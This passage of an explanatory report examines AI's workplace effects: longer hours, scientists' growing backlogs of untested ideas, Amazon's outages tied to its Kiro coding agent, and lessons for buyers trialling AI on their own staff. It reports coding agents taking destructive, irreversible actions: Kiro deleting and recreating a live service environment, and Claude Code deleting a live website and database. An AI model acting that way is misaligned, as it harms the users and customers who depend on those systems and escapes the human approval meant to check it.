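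The analysis cannot show whether AI lengthened the day or whether people who already worked long hours took up AI. In a smaller study, researchers from the Haas business school at Berkeley spent eight months observing a technology firm with about 200 staff, according to UNIAN's *Люди, які використовують ШІ, працюють щодня на 90 хвилин довше*. Staff worked faster, took on more tasks and spread their work over more hours, even when managers had not asked them to.

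Few companies had seen clear financial results from AI by early 2026. Platformer describes a survey of 4,454 chief executives in which 12% said AI had both raised revenue and cut costs, and 56% said they had got nothing out of it. Most companies had barely begun using agents by then, so the survey is a poor guide to results at the end of the year.

### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

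Scientists outside the AI companies, like Anthropic's staff, report having more ideas than they can pursue. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a 40-hour week, they would be doing what used to take 47 hours, a gain of about 18%.

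Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu, notes that nearly half of the scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and can test eight. With AI, it has 15 and can test nine. It runs an eighth more tests, but its backlog grows by six ideas a month instead of two. The larger backlog isn't necessarily bad, because the laboratory can pick its best nine ideas to test. But a count of new ideas would greatly exaggerate the laboratory's progress.

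AI companies can avoid some of this problem because their experiments run on computers, where an agent can launch and monitor them, whereas a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helped less in the laboratory. Checking AI's work also takes up part of the time it saves scientists, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

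The seven hours are the scientists' own estimate, and they may have overestimated, as METR's developers did. Most of the researchers who ran the study work for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI to scientists. The growing backlog is more persuasive because that result does not help to sell AI.

### Amazon's outages

Amazon is the best-documented case of a company outside the frontier laboratories that reportedly changed its rules after failures linked to AI coding. It is not a typical buyer, because it makes and sells Kiro, the coding agent involved in one of the failures.

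In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud-computing division let Kiro make changes to a service that customers use to track their costs. Kiro deleted and recreated the service's environment, interrupting the service for 13 hours. Amazon said the interruption affected only one region in mainland China and that no customers had asked about it, according to SoftwareSeni's *Amazon’s Internal Probe*.

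Amazon blamed the engineer's permissions, which were broader than expected. By default, Kiro asks before it acts. But employees told the Financial Times that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). The engineers also hadn't needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. The two explanations are compatible, because an agent made a destructive choice and nothing in the company's process stopped it.

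A much larger failure followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours. Customers could not complete purchases or see prices. Amazon attributed the outage to a faulty software deployment, the Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The company then called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of the incidents. The note also listed new uses of AI, for which safeguards were not yet fully established, as a contributing factor.

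According to the Financial Times, the note said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Tech Brew (2026) noted that Amazon disputed the reports of a new review process. Amazon called the meeting routine and said that only one of the incidents had involved AI. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, the company attributed that incident to an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not to faulty code written by AI. Nolan adds that someone removed the reference to AI from the document before the meeting.

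AI was clearly involved in the December failure, but the public evidence does not establish that AI caused the six-hour outage. Job cuts are another possible reason for the run of incidents. Ars Technica reports that several engineers blamed them for a rise in urgent problems, and Amazon had eliminated 16,000 corporate jobs in January. Its managers had meanwhile set a goal for 80% of developers to use Kiro every week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Cutting staff while increasing the use of AI coding tools leaves fewer people to check more code.

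The reported rule would have required the second approval that was missing in December. It may do less for AI-written code in general. In a 2025 survey that Nolan cites, senior engineers shipped nearly 2.5 times as much AI-generated code as junior ones, so with equal numbers of each, the junior engineers would account for only about 29% of the code. The rule also takes up senior engineers' time. If four junior engineers each submit ten AI-assisted changes a week, and each change takes 15 minutes to check, a senior engineer spends ten hours a week on approvals.

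### What a buyer can learn from its own staff

An organisation that tries an AI product on its own staff before offering it to customers can learn how the product handles the organisation's data, how long people need to check the results and which permissions are too broad. Test scores are a poor substitute for such a trial. Nolan cites a METR study in which human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed a well-known coding test.

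Organisations can apply some of the most useful lessons without knowing how the supplier trained the model. Nolan describes Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who let Claude Code update a website from a new laptop. Because of a mistake in the setup, the agent deleted the live site and a database containing years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with the hosting company's help, and concluded that he had removed the safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. Any organisation can restore such checks without changing the model.

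Like an AI company's staff, a buyer's employees are an imperfect stand-in for customers. Suppose a travel company tries out a booking assistant internally. Its employees will notice when the assistant gets the refund policy wrong, because they know the policy. But some customers will lie to the assistant to get refunds they aren't entitled to, which employees are unlikely to do.

A buyer also has too few sessions to see rare failures. If 50 employees each have two sessions a day for 20 working days, the company collects 2,000 sessions. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions has an 18% chance of appearing among them. Across 100 such companies there would be about 20 failures, but around 82 companies would see none and might conclude that the product was safe. Customers usually cannot see one another's failures, but the supplier could spot the pattern if they reported what they saw.

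A supplier can also change a product after the trial ends. When Anthropic accidentally made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning in March 2026, customers could notice worse results but could not inspect the change that caused them. A buyer can partly protect itself by keeping a fixed set of its own tasks and rerunning them after each update. It can also ask the supplier for notice of updates and of serious failures elsewhere, or switch to another supplier, which an AI company's staff are unlikely to do.

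Organisations that buy their AI have one advantage over AI companies in measuring what it is worth. If most of their staff have not yet started using agents, they can stagger access by lottery and compare staff who have agents with those still working without them. An AI company could stagger access to a new model in the same way, but it can no longer easily observe work done without agents.
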